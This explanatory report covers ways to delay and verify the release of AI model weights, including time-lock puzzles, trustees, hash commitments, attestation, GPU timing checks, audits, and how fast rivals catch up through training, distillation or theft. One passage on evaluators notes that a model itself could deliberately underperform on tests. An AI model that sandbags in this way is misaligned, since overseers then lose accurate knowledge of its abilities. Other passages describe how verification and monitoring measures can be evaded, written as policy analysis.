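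To make one round of the puzzle, the creator draws a secret number from a range such as 0 to 999, turns it into an input for the chip, and publishes the chip's response. The solver, who must have the same chip, tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until the response matches. The creator makes small numbers more likely than large ones, so that counting upwards is the fastest strategy and the solving time is easier to predict. With one experiment's settings, the solver needs about 418 attempts on average and the creator only one. At that ratio, making a one-year lock would take the creator's chip about 21 hours.

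One round could end quickly by luck, so a full puzzle chains many rounds together. It also includes extra data to correct misreadings, because a chip does not respond identically every time. An attacker could use that data to skip a few rounds, so the creator has to allow for this when setting the puzzle's length. In a test, a prototype solved the same 200-round puzzle 100 times, averaging about 81,500 attempts per solve with a standard deviation of only 90.

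The delay holds only if nobody can copy the chip, predict its responses with software, or tamper with it. Sayadi and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning programs have imitated many such circuits and that designing one they cannot imitate remains an open problem. They present their prototype as a test of timing, not of resistance to imitation. A setting on the prototype chip determines how long each response takes, so the lock also needs a case that prevents an attacker from reaching that setting.

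Sayadi and colleagues suggest uses such as digital inheritances, where one heir receives one device. With published weights, thousands of people would be waiting for whoever held the chip to solve the puzzle and share the key. They might never get the key if the chip broke or if the holder deliberately destroyed the chip to cancel the release. The holder would be a kind of custodian, but could not open the file early if the assumptions were correct.

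### Locking a model's weights

The five methods differ most in who could open the file early and who could stop it from opening:

| Method | What sets the date | Who could open it early | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trustee | The calendar | The trustee or a thief | The trustee |
| Three of five trustees | The calendar | Any three | Any three |
| tlock, with 13 of 23 computers | The round number | Any 13 | Any 11, for every file in that round |
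| Time-lock puzzle | The fastest solver | Anyone with a faster chip or the factors of n | Nobody |
| Physical puzzle | The speed of one chip | Anyone who can imitate or alter the chip | Whoever holds the chip |

None of these methods prevents the developer from releasing the weights early. A developer that runs a hosted version keeps an unencrypted copy, which it can publish at any time. If it only wants others to wait, it can keep the file on its own servers without encrypting it.

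Publishing a locked file makes it harder for a developer to back out of releasing the contents later. That could help researchers and businesses that plan around an open-weight model and fear that the developer will change its mind, go bankrupt or sell itself to a rival. But Rivest and colleagues point out that, in their scheme with trustees, an observer cannot tell whether an encrypted file contains the promised message or junk. The same would be true of weights, so users would still have to trust that the developer had encrypted the real ones.

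With a time-lock puzzle, the developer gives up control on the day it posts the file. Suppose OpenAI had posted gpt-oss in June 2025 behind a puzzle set for mid-July. When Sam Altman decided that the model needed more safety tests, nobody could have postponed the release. A developer would therefore have to finish testing before it posted the puzzle, and could use the delay only to let defenders and the public prepare.

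A puzzle could also give the longest head start to an attacker. If an attacker's chip were 20 times faster than an ordinary computer's, it could open a one-year lock after 18 days. An attacker who kept quiet would then have the weights for about 347 days before anyone using an ordinary computer. An early-access programme at least lets the developer choose who gets the weights first. The developer could shorten the attacker's head start by publishing the key on the planned date, but could eliminate it only by giving everyone the weights early.

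Publishing encrypted weights makes theft easier in one respect. To steal unpublished weights, a thief has to copy hundreds of gigabytes out of a guarded data centre, perhaps without setting off an alarm. Once the encrypted file is public, the thief needs only the 32-byte key, or the two primes if the developer failed to erase them. Encryption also can't prevent rival models from offering the same capability before the lock opens.

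Trustees who can refuse to release a key are a better fit for model weights. A developer could split the key among five organisations, such as a government testing institute, a university and a civil-society group, and require four of them to release it. Any two could stop the release if late tests went badly. The trustees could also agree to postpone the release briefly, which neither a time-lock puzzle nor the ordinary version of tlock allows.

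This gives the trustees considerable power. Two of them could block a harmless model for political or commercial reasons, and a government might order several to refuse. The developer could reduce this danger by publishing in advance which test results would justify a refusal and requiring the trustees to explain any refusal in public. It could also add a time-lock puzzle so that the trustees couldn't block the release forever, but then nobody could cancel it permanently.

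An automatic lock suits an embargoed report on a software flaw better than it suits model weights, because the report usually becomes less dangerous as users install the patch. A researcher could use tlock to lock a report until 90 days after telling the vendor. The vendor could not then delay publication by pressuring the researcher, but it also could not get the usual 30-day extension, however good its reasons. The researcher would therefore have to choose between day 90 and day 120 before locking the report.

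## Checking that a delay was kept

Anyone can see when a tlock file opens. Most of the delays of 2026 used no lock, so outsiders had to take the developer's word that it had waited. The statement "we kept the delay" combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The released model is the one the testers examined | Matching fingerprints of the weights, or a statement signed by the chip that runs them | Any later change breaks the match |
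| The stated time passed | A fingerprint with a date from outside the company | Depends on whoever supplies the date |
| Nobody outside the permitted group had the model | Access logs, limits on outgoing data, interviews with staff | Copying leaves no mark on the original |
| The developer ran the promised tests | A test plan fixed in advance, and an evaluator who watched | Tests can miss what a model can do |
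| The release followed the rule | A published rule and the results to compare with it | A vague rule fits almost any decision |

A developer can keep some parts of its promise and fail to keep others. For example, it might wait six months and release exactly the model it tested, but a partner's employee might have been sharing copies since the first week.

### A fingerprint for the weights

A developer can commit to a model's exact weights before releasing them. It runs the weights through a hash function and publishes only the resulting string of characters. After the release, anyone can hash the downloaded file and compare the two strings. If they match, the file is the one the developer committed to.

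Abadi and colleagues define a commitment as hiding, so that readers learn nothing about the contents before the developer reveals them, and binding, so that the developer cannot later reveal different contents. In the hash-based form, the developer joins a secret random number, *r*, to the file, *x*, publishes the hash of both, G(x‖r), and reveals *x* and *r* together at the end. The random number matters when the contents are easy to guess. Without it, if the file contained only the word "passed" or "failed", a reader could hash both words and see which one matched.

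Even a tiny change produces an unrelated hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop makes it begin ef537f25. Likewise, changing one of a model's 405 billion weights from 0.5137 to 0.5138 would give a different hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows even the smallest substitution, but not whether the developer changed one weight or swapped the whole model.

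Even an honest developer may release weights that do not match the original hash. Fine-tuning the model to fix a fault that testers find in the second month would break the match, as would storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it to customers. They suggest a cryptographically secure record of every version, which might let an outsider confirm that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes.

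More simply, the developer could commit to each new version and describe what changed. Testers could then repeat the most important tests on the final version. An inspector with enough computing power could also repeat the declared fine-tuning and see whether it produced the same weights. The inspector would need the same model of processor, because different processor models round numbers slightly differently and a single rounding difference would change the hash.

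A commitment also needs a date that the developer cannot alter. The developer could print the hash in a newspaper, or ask a timestamping service to sign it along with the time. Either method shows that the file existed by then, which stops the developer from claiming that a 14-day wait began a week earlier than it did.

### Anthropic's commitments to unpatched flaws

Anthropic has used commitments for software flaws. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were not yet fully patched, so publishing the evidence would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) instead includes hashes of reports and exploits that Anthropic already had, including some for web browsers, operating systems and a phone's lock screen.

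In the post, Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August. In its launch announcement, published the same day as the post, Anthropic promised to reveal the specifics after a fix was in place. The two promises conflict if a vendor takes more than 135 days to write a patch, and a reader could not tell in advance which one the company would keep.

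Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes don't prove anything about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Readers won't know whether the flaws are real until they can read the documents.

By 2 November, the ledger on Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard held 7,349 commitments. At first, an entry shows only its hash and a date. Its status and severity appear once Anthropic has reported the flaw, and the name of the affected software appears only when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays in the ledger with a label. Otherwise, a company could commit to many guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones.

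The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants to prove when an entry appeared needs a copy of the page saved at that time.

The hashes also don't show how many flaws have been repaired. On 2 November, the dashboard listed 629 patches that Anthropic knew of. A commitment lets an outsider check that the text of a report hasn't changed, but they still have to ask the maintainers whether they have shipped a fix.

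### Verifiable delay functions

A verifiable delay function (VDF) can provide evidence of elapsed time without a trusted clock. It is a slow calculation whose steps must run one after another, with a proof that others can check quickly. *Efficient verifiable delay functions* (Wesolowski, 2018) builds one from the repeated squaring used in time-lock puzzles.

The prover does the slow work, and the verifier checks it. All the arithmetic below is modulo n, as in a time-lock puzzle.

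1. The prover starts with a number g, squares it T times and announces the result, y = g^(2^T).
2. The verifier then picks a random prime number, ℓ.
3. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ to get a quotient q and a remainder r, and sends the proof π = g^q.
4. The verifier calculates r = 2^T mod ℓ and accepts if π^ℓ · g^r = y.

The equation holds because 2^T = qℓ + r. Raising π to the power ℓ gives g^(qℓ), and multiplying by g^r gives g^(qℓ + r), which is g^(2^T).

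For example, the earlier puzzle had n = 253, g = 2 and T = 10, and ten squarings gave y = 71. Suppose the verifier picks ℓ = 7. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, q is 146 and r is 2. The prover sends π = 2^146 mod 253 = 31. The verifier calculates 31^7 × 2^2 mod 253 and gets 71, which matches the claimed y.

Checking saves no work when there are only ten squarings. For the 80 trillion squarings of LCS35, the verifier would need only a few hundred multiplications, because r takes fewer than 50 steps to calculate and ℓ can be a few dozen digits long.

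The verifier must choose ℓ after the prover has announced y. A cheating prover who knew that ℓ would be 7 could pick any proof, such as π = 3, calculate 3^7 × 2^2 mod 253 = 146, and claim that y was 146. The prover would pass the check without doing the required squarings. Such details are easy to get wrong, and Boneh, Bünz and Fisch demonstrate an attack on a natural but incorrect implementation in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*.

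The check would also fail if the developer chose n itself and kept its prime factors, because it could then produce y almost at once. To prevent this, Wesolowski describes a way to set up the function so that nobody, including whoever does the setup, knows such a shortcut.

A developer could apply a VDF to a delay by deriving g from the hash of the weights. A valid proof would then show that somebody did T squarings after those weights existed, but the time this took depends on the hardware. The 31.5 trillion squarings of a "one-year" lock would have taken Fabrot's desktop processor more than a year and Cryptophage's chip about 24 days, so a sceptic should accept the proof as evidence of at most 24 days' delay. A dated hash is more precise if the sceptic trusts whoever supplied the date.

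The proof also doesn't show who had the weights in the meantime. The developer could have sent them to someone else on the first day without changing any of the squarings.

### Models that stay on a server

A customer cannot hash the weights of a hosted model, because the file stays on the developer's servers. The developer could have one model tested and serve another.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes spot checks on the server's calculations. The customer starts with a commitment to the weights of the right model. When the server answers a question, it also commits to all the intermediate values it calculated. The customer picks one output value at random, asks for the values that produced it, and repeats that small calculation with the correct weights. The customer then picks one of those earlier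 values and does the same, working back to the original question.

Checking a whole path matters because the differences between two models usually appeared late in the calculation, so a single check at a random point could easily come too early to detect them.

In experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test caught every swap to a model that behaved very differently. Producing the proof took milliseconds, while an earlier method that proves every step correct took about 15 minutes for language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

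The faster method is designed to detect a substantially different model, so it might miss a lightly fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards. It also reveals some information about the model that a developer may want to keep private.

Attestation instead relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The TEE can hash the model's code and weights and sign the hash with a private key stored in the chip. An inspector compares the hash signed during the tests with the one signed during public use.

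Scher and Thiergart consider this mostly solved in principle. But when they wrote in November 2024, Nvidia's H100 supported it on only one processor at a time, while Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight. They estimated that a dependable version would take one to four years.

A dishonest developer also has physical access to the machines. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, list several practical attacks that have broken TEEs, and point out that Nvidia's system is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks. Someone who extracted the chip's private key could sign a false hash. Even an honest signature covers only the model on that chip, so another copy could be running elsewhere.

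### Access logs and timing measurements

An access log records who opened the weights, when, and how much data they moved. To make the log hard to rewrite, the developer can put a hash of the previous entry in each new one and send the latest hash to an outsider every day. Deleting an old entry would then break the chain of hashes. But an administrator who copies the disk directly might not create a log entry.

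The chips provide little independent evidence. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI, has no built-in tamper-proof log, and whoever controls the computer around it can reset or forge its activity counters.

They therefore looked for signs of activity that don't depend on those counters. An outside challenger sends the GPU a task and times the reply. If the GPU is also running a language model, the two jobs compete and the reply comes late. The researchers tried four kinds of task:

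| Task | What it occupies | GPU used in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a number whose hash meets a target | Many parallel calculations and memory | T4 |
| Work through many VDFs at once | General-purpose computing units | T4 |
| Multiply large matrices | The units that do most AI calculations | H100 |
| Hash a large block of stored random data | The GPU's own memory | H100 |

The memory test gave the clearest result. The challenger first fills most of an H100 GPU's memory with 60 gigabytes of random data. It later asks, at an unpredictable moment, for a hash that requires reading the data. An owner who has moved the data to ordinary computer memory to make room for a large model has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements, the difference in response time between keeping the data on the GPU and moving it exceeded 350 milliseconds. Running Qwen2.5-72B, a large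 language model, forced some of the data out of the GPU and produced a visible delay.

The other three tasks ran continuously, so they used more power and slowed legitimate work. The memory test caused almost no slowdown because it ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes, but it took up memory that a model could have used.

Monfared and colleagues present these as statistical signals rather than cryptographic proof. They set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed violations, so nobody yet knows how often an inspector would accuse an honest developer. An owner who knows the method may also find ways around it.

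Timing how quickly chips reply could help check a promise to leave certain chips idle. It would be less useful for checking Anthropic's decision to start pre-training in January 2027, because the company still needs GPUs to serve customers, and a slow reply does not show whether a chip is serving or training. It also would not reveal whether weights were stolen, since a thief can copy a file without using a GPU.

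### Checks between states

Governments with their own intelligence services are harder to check. Scher and Thiergart consider how countries such as the United States and China could verify an agreement about AI development, assuming that each might put substantial resources into cheating.

If two states agreed to postpone any training run above a certain size, inspectors would first have to find the relevant chips, count them in data centres and install cameras to check that they stayed there. The operator of each data centre would then declare what the chips had been used for. Inspectors could check these declarations by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both states trusted. They could also add up the declared chip hours to see whether enough were unaccounted for to allow a secret training run.

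The calculation is imprecise because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors allow for that much repetition, someone who is cheating can hide undeclared work within the allowance. A state could also divide a banned run among many small data centres.

Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The chips can still send answers to users but can't efficiently join a larger training run.

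Most of the technical methods in the report needed years of development, but it argues that physical access can often substitute for them. It also expects that interviews and whistleblowers would be effective, and that programmes for both could start within a year. International inspectors might interview AI staff in neutral locations, and a state could offer asylum to those who report violations. If a promise is loosely worded, people can also answer questions about it that can't be settled by checking a hash.

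*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds it largely unclear how to combine the methods so that they cover one another's weak points without introducing new ones. For example, inspectors who enter a data centre to confirm that the weights are secure could steal them themselves. In September 2026 the US government was reluctant to let even Britain test new American models first, so it would probably resist giving a rival's inspectors much deeper access.

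### Evaluators and auditors

Technical evidence helps least with the last two claims, that the developer ran the promised tests and followed its own rule. Before testing starts, a developer can commit to a test plan that specifies which results would lead it to postpone release. OpenAI specified no such results for GPT-2, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had followed a rule.

Scher and Thiergart say that self-reported results provide very little confidence on their own. Once a model is public, outsiders can repeat the tests and compare the results. But a developer, or the model itself, could deliberately underperform in a test, and an honest tester may lack the time or skill to bring out everything a model can do.

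An evaluator who works inside the company can watch this process as it happens. They could attend the tests, read the access logs and ask engineers why a release date had moved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

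An evaluator who finds that the company broke a delay may be unable to tell anyone if the company can dismiss them at will or must approve what they publish. The evaluator should at least be able to state publicly whether the company kept each promise, even if the test details stay private. Evaluators who stay for years may also become too friendly with the people they watch, which is a reason to rotate them.

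The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor usually arrives later than an embedded evaluator and works from records, so the audit can be only as reliable as the logs and commitments the company kept. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that gave its auditor incomplete records might face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

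Illinois audits start in 2028, too late to catch a broken delay in 2026 or 2027 as it happens. They can detect one afterwards only if they cover those years and the developer has kept its records. An audit requirement in law would still have an advantage over the accord, because a company could not simply withdraw from it.

Employees may notice a violation before any of these people do. But California's whistleblower protection might not cover an employee who knows only that the company released a model two weeks early, because an early release alone may not count as a substantial public danger.

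### Copies that nobody knows about

None of these people or methods can prove that no secret copy of the weights exists. A copy is identical to the original file, and making one does not change the original or its hash. Inspectors can search the machines they know about, but a copy may be stored somewhere they don't know about.

A developer can slow copying by limiting the data centre's outgoing bandwidth, which gives the security team more time to notice. An 810-gigabyte model takes about 11 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second, but 75 days at one megabit a second. The limit doesn't stop someone who can enter the building from carrying out a disk. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to know where every copy is running is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored locations, provided the security also stops insiders.

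Good monitoring makes an undetected theft less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will steal the weights during a delay, and that the monitoring would detect 90% of thefts. If no alarm sounds, the chance that the weights were stolen falls to about 1.1%. If the monitoring would detect only half of thefts, the chance falls to about 5.3%. These figures are illustrative, and a developer would struggle to estimate the detection rate because it cannot count the thefts it missed.

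How much a secret copy matters depends on why the developer is delaying access. If the developer wants time to find faults before millions of people use the model, the delay keeps most of its benefit even if one copy is stolen. The same is true if the aim is to keep the model from casual misusers, as long as the thief doesn't publish the weights. Theft does more damage when the delay is meant to give defenders a head start, because a single capable attacker can use the model against software that nobody has patched yet.

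That attacker would also be hard to spot. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for signs of a powerful model in a country's economy or armed forces, but warn that its use in cyber operations or AI research may be hard to detect.

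## How technical progress shortens a delay

A developer can delay a model's public release for as long as it promised and still fail to keep the model's capabilities from attackers. By the time the delay ends, an attacker may have trained a comparable model, downloaded a rival's, copied the original's abilities from its answers, or stolen its weights. Commey treats such routes as running in parallel, so the attacker's wait ends when the fastest one succeeds, and blocking some routes does little good if a quick one remains open.

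Technical progress speeds up some of these routes more than others. Cheaper training helps anyone who builds a model, but not someone who steals one, because a thief doesn't pay for training.

### Catch-up time

Suppose a model cost C dollars to train, and somebody with a smaller budget, B, wants one that is equally good. Better algorithms and data divide the computation needed by a factor g each year. Better hardware means that a dollar buys h times as much computation as it did a year earlier. After t years, the same capability therefore costs C/(g·h)^t. The smaller actor can afford it at the time T when this cost has fallen to B:

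C/(g·h)^T = B

Rearranging gives (g·h)^T = C/B, and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g·h)

For example, if the original training run cost $100 million and the actor has $10 million, C/B is 10 and its logarithm is 2.30. If g is 6 and hardware does not improve (h = 1), the logarithm of g·h is 1.79, so T is 2.30/1.79, or about 1.3 years. Other values give:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data (g) | Tenfold gap, h = 1 | Tenfold gap, h = 1.3 | Thousandfold gap, h = 1 |
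|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.83 years | 0.76 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.56 years | 0.53 years | 1.7 years |

The hardware rate h of 1.3, meaning 30% more computation per dollar each year, is only an illustration. It shortens the wait by almost five months if g is 3, but by 12 days if g is 60. A chip shortage could push h below 1 for a while, even if new chips are faster, because h depends on the price buyers pay for computation.

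Each tenfold increase in the budget gap adds the same amount of time to the wait. A criminal group with a thousandth of the leader's money therefore waits three times as long as a company with a tenth of it. If g is 6, the group would need almost four years, so it would do better to wait for somebody else to publish a model.

The formula covers one successful training run. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data collection, and it assumes the smaller actor knows the best current methods.

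### How fast training gets cheaper

The lowest rate in the table, 3, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on models from 2012 to 2023. The paper covers only pre-training, not the later stages, such as teaching a model to reason, that account for much of the recent progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures. Gundlach and colleagues found about 3 after removing the effect of falling hardware prices, and in 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about 4.

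The rate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test results, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, and assumed that

score = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much the score rises with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 in three families of Meta's Llama models. The natural logarithm of the computation needed for a given score therefore falls by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 a year, so the computation itself falls about sixfold (e^1.77 ≈ 6).

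Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4 and Llama 3.1 a rate of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A tenfold gap closes in seven months if k is 50, but if k is 1 it never closes unless hardware gets cheaper or the follower finds more money.

Followers often increase their budgets. On the same scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, partly because developers kept spending more on training. A tenfold difference in computation corresponds to 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 units. If leader and follower increase their spending at the same pace, the follower is 0.39/0.55 = 0.7 years behind, or about eight months, compared with the 1.3 years that the formula gives for a fixed budget.

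The two highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that needed the least computation to reach that level at the time of their release, to measure how quickly the requirement fell. The median line shows the requirement falling by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives a factor of about 60.

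The individual lines range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and some rest on only two models. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed both, the weighted figure fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that claim but still objected that the average relied heavily on very little data. The critic also pointed out that developers may tune later models more closely to benchmarks. The author expected a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2 and 200.

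Catching up looks easy when the leader has used computation wastefully. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and 16 days later the Chinese company Alibaba published a new version of its open-weight Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computation to train, yet it scored less than two points higher on Epoch's capability index. (Epoch labels the estimate for Grok 4 speculative.) The gap in computation reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, not a hundredfold improvement in algorithms over 16 days. Matching Grok 4 never required close to the amount of computation xAI used.

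Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess that technical progress cuts the cost of training an equally capable model by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. A tenfold gap would close in a year at the best-guess rate, in 3.3 years at the slow end of the range, and in seven months at the fast end. A developer relying on the cost of training to protect a withheld model cannot tell from these estimates whether that protection will last months or years.

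The delay itself can also change g. MIRI distinguishes catching up with an existing capability from advancing the frontier, and argues that followers might move faster because they can train on the leader's outputs, may learn its methods, and know that the goal is achievable. A developer that keeps a model entirely secret denies its rivals all three advantages, but one that offers a hosted version and withholds only the weights still gives them at least the outputs and the knowledge that the goal is achievable.

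### How far behind open-weight models are

Most people who want a capable model will never train one, so their wait depends on how soon somebody else publishes the weights of a model that is good enough.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier put the average at three months. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks twice as long when measured by OpenAI's pace.

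The choice of comparison matters for single models too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag was more than eight months measured from GPT-5 and five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The margins of error are wider than the differences between these scores.

For delays meant to protect software, the lag in hacking ability is more relevant than a general average. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches each open model with a closed one that performs about as well and compares their release dates. On 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a program to see how it works, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network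 that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

This is where AISI's range of four to seven months comes from. For open models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. An older AISI figure, four to eight months in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, used external data, so it is not part of the same trend. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results from short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

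*How far behind are open models?* reached a less worrying conclusion for developers that withhold weights. The study, by the team that runs WeirdML, a test of programming for machine learning, covers 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team set a series of score thresholds and measured how long after a closed model first crossed each one an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. The current lag was four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. It had been growing on both kinds since January 2025.

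The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that some open developers train on benchmark questions or close imitations of them. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had exceptionally strong scores but a brittleness that made him suspect Moonshot had tuned it to the tests. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, though Clark also described the narrowing cyber gap as real. According to the 17-benchmark analysis, private tests can also understate open models' abilities, because testers often run the models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.

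AISI's finding that the lag in cyber skills is shrinking and the finding that the general lag is growing may both be right, because they concern different skills. AISI wrote its own short tasks, so the improvement in hacking is less likely to come from tuning models to public benchmarks.

These figures all measure how old a closed model was when an open one matched it, so they cannot show when an open model will match today's best closed model. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A developer deciding how long to withhold a model with an unusually large lead could therefore be badly wrong to assume that open models will catch up in four months.

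Kimi K3 was the first strong test. In July 2026 UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tried the model shortly before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading US models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
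| Score for writing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers had switched off the safeguards around the US models, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had completed it earlier. The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern in its test of long attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the test at the end of 2025. According to the company's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, closed models first solved some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so within months.

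### Why an attacker's wait is different

Commey cautioned that the lag between two release dates is not the same as how long a particular attacker has to wait. The lag can overstate the wait, because misuse requires only a fixed level of capability. If an open model from last year can already write the exploit, the attacker does not have to wait, however far open models trail on average.

The lag can also understate the time before an attack. After downloading a model, an attacker has to find hardware, get the software working, choose a target and gain access to it. These steps happen in sequence, so if the open model arrives after four months, setup takes one month and preparing the attack takes two, the attack comes after seven months. The time each step takes depends on the attacker's skill, money, organisation and infrastructure, which are all part of the profile that Zhang wants testers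 to write down. A state agency might need days for steps that would take a lone novice a year, if the novice manages them at all.

A model can also match another's average score while lacking a particular skill. According to Commey, a model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own. GLM-5.2 fits that description, since it came closer to the frontier on AISI's short tasks than on the long attack.

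Release dates also leave out the time between a developer finishing a model and releasing it. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, an equivalent open model in August is four months behind the release but seven months behind the model's completion. Whether those three months protect anyone depends on how rivals make progress. A rival working independently can continue during the delay and may catch up by the release date, while one that learns from the model's answers cannot start until it gets access.

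### Distillation and theft

Distillation, or training a student model on a teacher model's answers, can save much computation. *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with only about 3% of the computation. By the formula above, a saving that large closes a thirtyfold budget gap at once.

When a developer sells hosted access to a model but withholds its weights, a rival can still reproduce much of what the model can do by training its own model on enough of the answers, a technique called distillation. Banning accounts that collect answers in bulk slows this down, although a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through intermediaries.

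Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the test results lend this some support, because Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. A model trained on Fable's answers would show this gap, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and the model would have seen few examples of hacking.

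The argument is reasonable but far from proof. A model would also look better on popular benchmarks than on a government's hacking tests if its developer had tuned it to those benchmarks or worked less on security. The timing also leaves room for doubt, because the US suspension meant the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected many of Fable 5's answers in that time and used them in the last stage of training, but it could not have built the whole model on them.

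If The Decoder's explanation is right, filters block attackers' direct requests and also keep dangerous answers out of the student model's training data. Distillation would then leave in place the part of a delay that matters most for security. But the student may still acquire general programming skill, and its owner can train it on hacking separately.

A stolen copy of the weights has every ability of the original, including those the filters hide. The thief needs no training budget, so the catch-up formula does not apply. More efficient algorithms and cheaper chips hardly affect the theft, but they lower the cost of using the stolen model. Unless the thief publishes the weights, the delay may end for a single government while everyone else is still waiting.

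US export controls on chips affect only some of these routes. According to Commey, they might delay new substitutes by making training harder, but a Chinese laboratory that has already finished a model can still publish it.

### Having the weights and running them

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes apiece, leaving no room for the memory needed to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. If each cost as much as the H100s in Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, together they would cost at least $1.6 million. By contrast, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on one 80-gigabyte processor, and the smaller version needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which some home computers have.

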